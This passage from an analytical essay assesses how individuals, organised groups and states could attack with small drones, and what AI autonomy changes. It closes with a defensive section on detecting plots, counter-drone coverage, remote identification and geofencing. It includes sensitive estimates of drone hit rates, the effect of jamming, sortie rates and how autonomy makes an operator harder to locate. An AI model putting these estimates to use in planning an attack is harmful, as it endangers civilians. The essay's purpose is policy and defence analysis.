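| Distance | a few kilometres | usually up to 10 or 20 km with small drones | hundreds of kilometres or more, with carriers or engines |
| Drones | one to three in known plots | a dozen to somewhat over 100 | thousands a day |
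| Duration | one flight | hours, or longer with territory | years |
| Main limit | skill, and detection beforehand | supply and trained people | defence, and energy for each drone |
| What better AI changes | easier flying, perhaps several drones per person | fewer pilots, less harm from jamming | more hits per drone |

**An individual** rarely needs much energy, because a person can usually travel most of the way by ordinary transport, and a camera quadcopter's battery holds enough for a short trip. Most individuals fail because they lack skill with weapons or because the police stop them. Better AI makes flying easier and could let one person launch several drones, but it does not provide the drones' weapons, and trying to obtain those is one way plotters expose themselves. In the Queensland case, the seven suspects had 20 kilograms of explosive material and home-made guns.

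An attack by one person with one or a few drones is realistic now. It could kill a prominent person or several people in a crowd, or cause panic or close an airport without killing anyone. Mass killing on the scale shown in the film is less realistic, because it would require a thousand times as many working weapons.

**An organised group** can have pilots, workshops and money. If it is a hidden cell, though, each extra drone means more buying, storage and testing that somebody might notice. If a group had 20 FPV drones as unreliable as those Jajcay's team used, about 15 would be fit to fly. At his team's hit rate, six would succeed, or about ten if nobody jammed them. A new group would probably do worse, because his pilots practised every week in a war, although a civilian site may have no jammers.

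Groups also have trouble sustaining attacks. The 20 operators who reportedly went to HTS could use up 150 single-use drones in under two hours if each flew back-to-back 15-minute sorties. A group needs resupply to continue, and the groups that have managed this held territory or had government support. Autonomy would remove the shortage of pilots without adding to a group's stock of drones.

A co-ordinated attack with dozens of drones is therefore realistic for a group with territory or a sponsor, and an attack with more than 100 has already happened. For a small hidden cell, a handful of drones is more plausible. The difference between these two kinds of group would narrow if a sponsor supplied finished autonomous drones in bulk. This is the most credible way that large-scale terrorism could follow from Choussat's argument.

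**A state** can supply thousands of drones and replace its losses. Batteries still limit each small drone to minutes of powered flight, but a state can pay for carriers to take the drones part of the way, or build larger aircraft with engines. It also faces the best defences, because its likely opponents are other states. AI that raises the hit rate helps a state most, because a state has more drones to use it on.

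A state could probably kill many civilians with small drones, but it could also do so with missiles, artillery or bombs, which carry more and do not depend on a battery. Small drones offer an advantage mainly to a state that lacks those weapons or wants to threaten people while leaving buildings intact. Battery figures cannot show whether any government wants such a deterrent, which Scharre argued in 2018 is a political question.

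### How the limits help defenders

A drone with a short range must be launched nearby, but autonomy makes the launch point much harder to find. DJI rates the Mavic 4 Pro's radio link at 1.5 to 6 kilometres in a city, so the pilot is probably within an area of 7 to 113 square kilometres. If the drone flies itself, only the battery limits its range. Its one-way range of 41 kilometres expands the search area to about 5,300 square kilometres, nearly 50 times the larger of those two areas.

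The search area is even smaller for smaller drones. One that flies for 10 minutes at 5 metres per second must have started within 3 kilometres of its target, an area of 28 square kilometres. A heavy load or a headwind reduces the distance further. Investigators who recover a drone can estimate its maximum range from its battery and mass, but a carrier may have brought it part of the way.

Short distances also give defenders little warning. A drone that flies at 54 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in 200 seconds, so defenders have to decide most things in advance, including who has authority to act. In December 2025 the United States extended powers against drones to state and local police at certain sites, according to Paterson and Khalil. Identifying the pilot afterwards can also be hard. They report about 350 drone intrusions at 100 American military installations in 2024, and say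 the authorities could not identify the operators after weeks of investigation.

Detecting plots before an attack has worked better so far, and it becomes easier as a plan grows. Kallenborn and colleagues recommend that governments work with drone makers and sellers to notice mass purchases, interest in software that controls several drones at once, and suspicious experiments. Most large orders come from farmers, film crews and light-show companies, so a large order alone is weak evidence of a plot. Purchase monitoring can make a 50-drone attack much riskier to prepare, but it will miss the more likely single-drone attack because one person buying one drone will not stand out.

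Physical defences can protect only selected places. Counter-drone equipment for small targets is cheap by the standards of air defence, but Paterson and Khalil note that each system covers only a small area and needs constant monitoring. If a system protected everything within 2 kilometres, a city of 1,000 square kilometres would need at least 80, even with no overlap. Different sensors also miss different drones, so each site needs several kinds of sensor. This is affordable for airports and large public events but not for every street, and Choussat's case is strongest on this point.

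Paterson and Khalil also want governments to make built-in safety features a condition of sale. Remote identification, which broadcasts a drone's identity and location, helps police tell careless hobbyists from possible attackers. Geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of restricted areas, prevents accidents and may stop an unskilled attacker. Neither stops someone who builds a drone or alters its software. DJI, which has about 70 per cent of the consumer market, also announced in November 2025 that it would replace its strict geofencing with warnings. For home-made parts, Paterson and Khalil propose a shared list of prohibited 3D-printing designs, which printer makers and file-sharing sites could block without restricting ordinary hobbyists.
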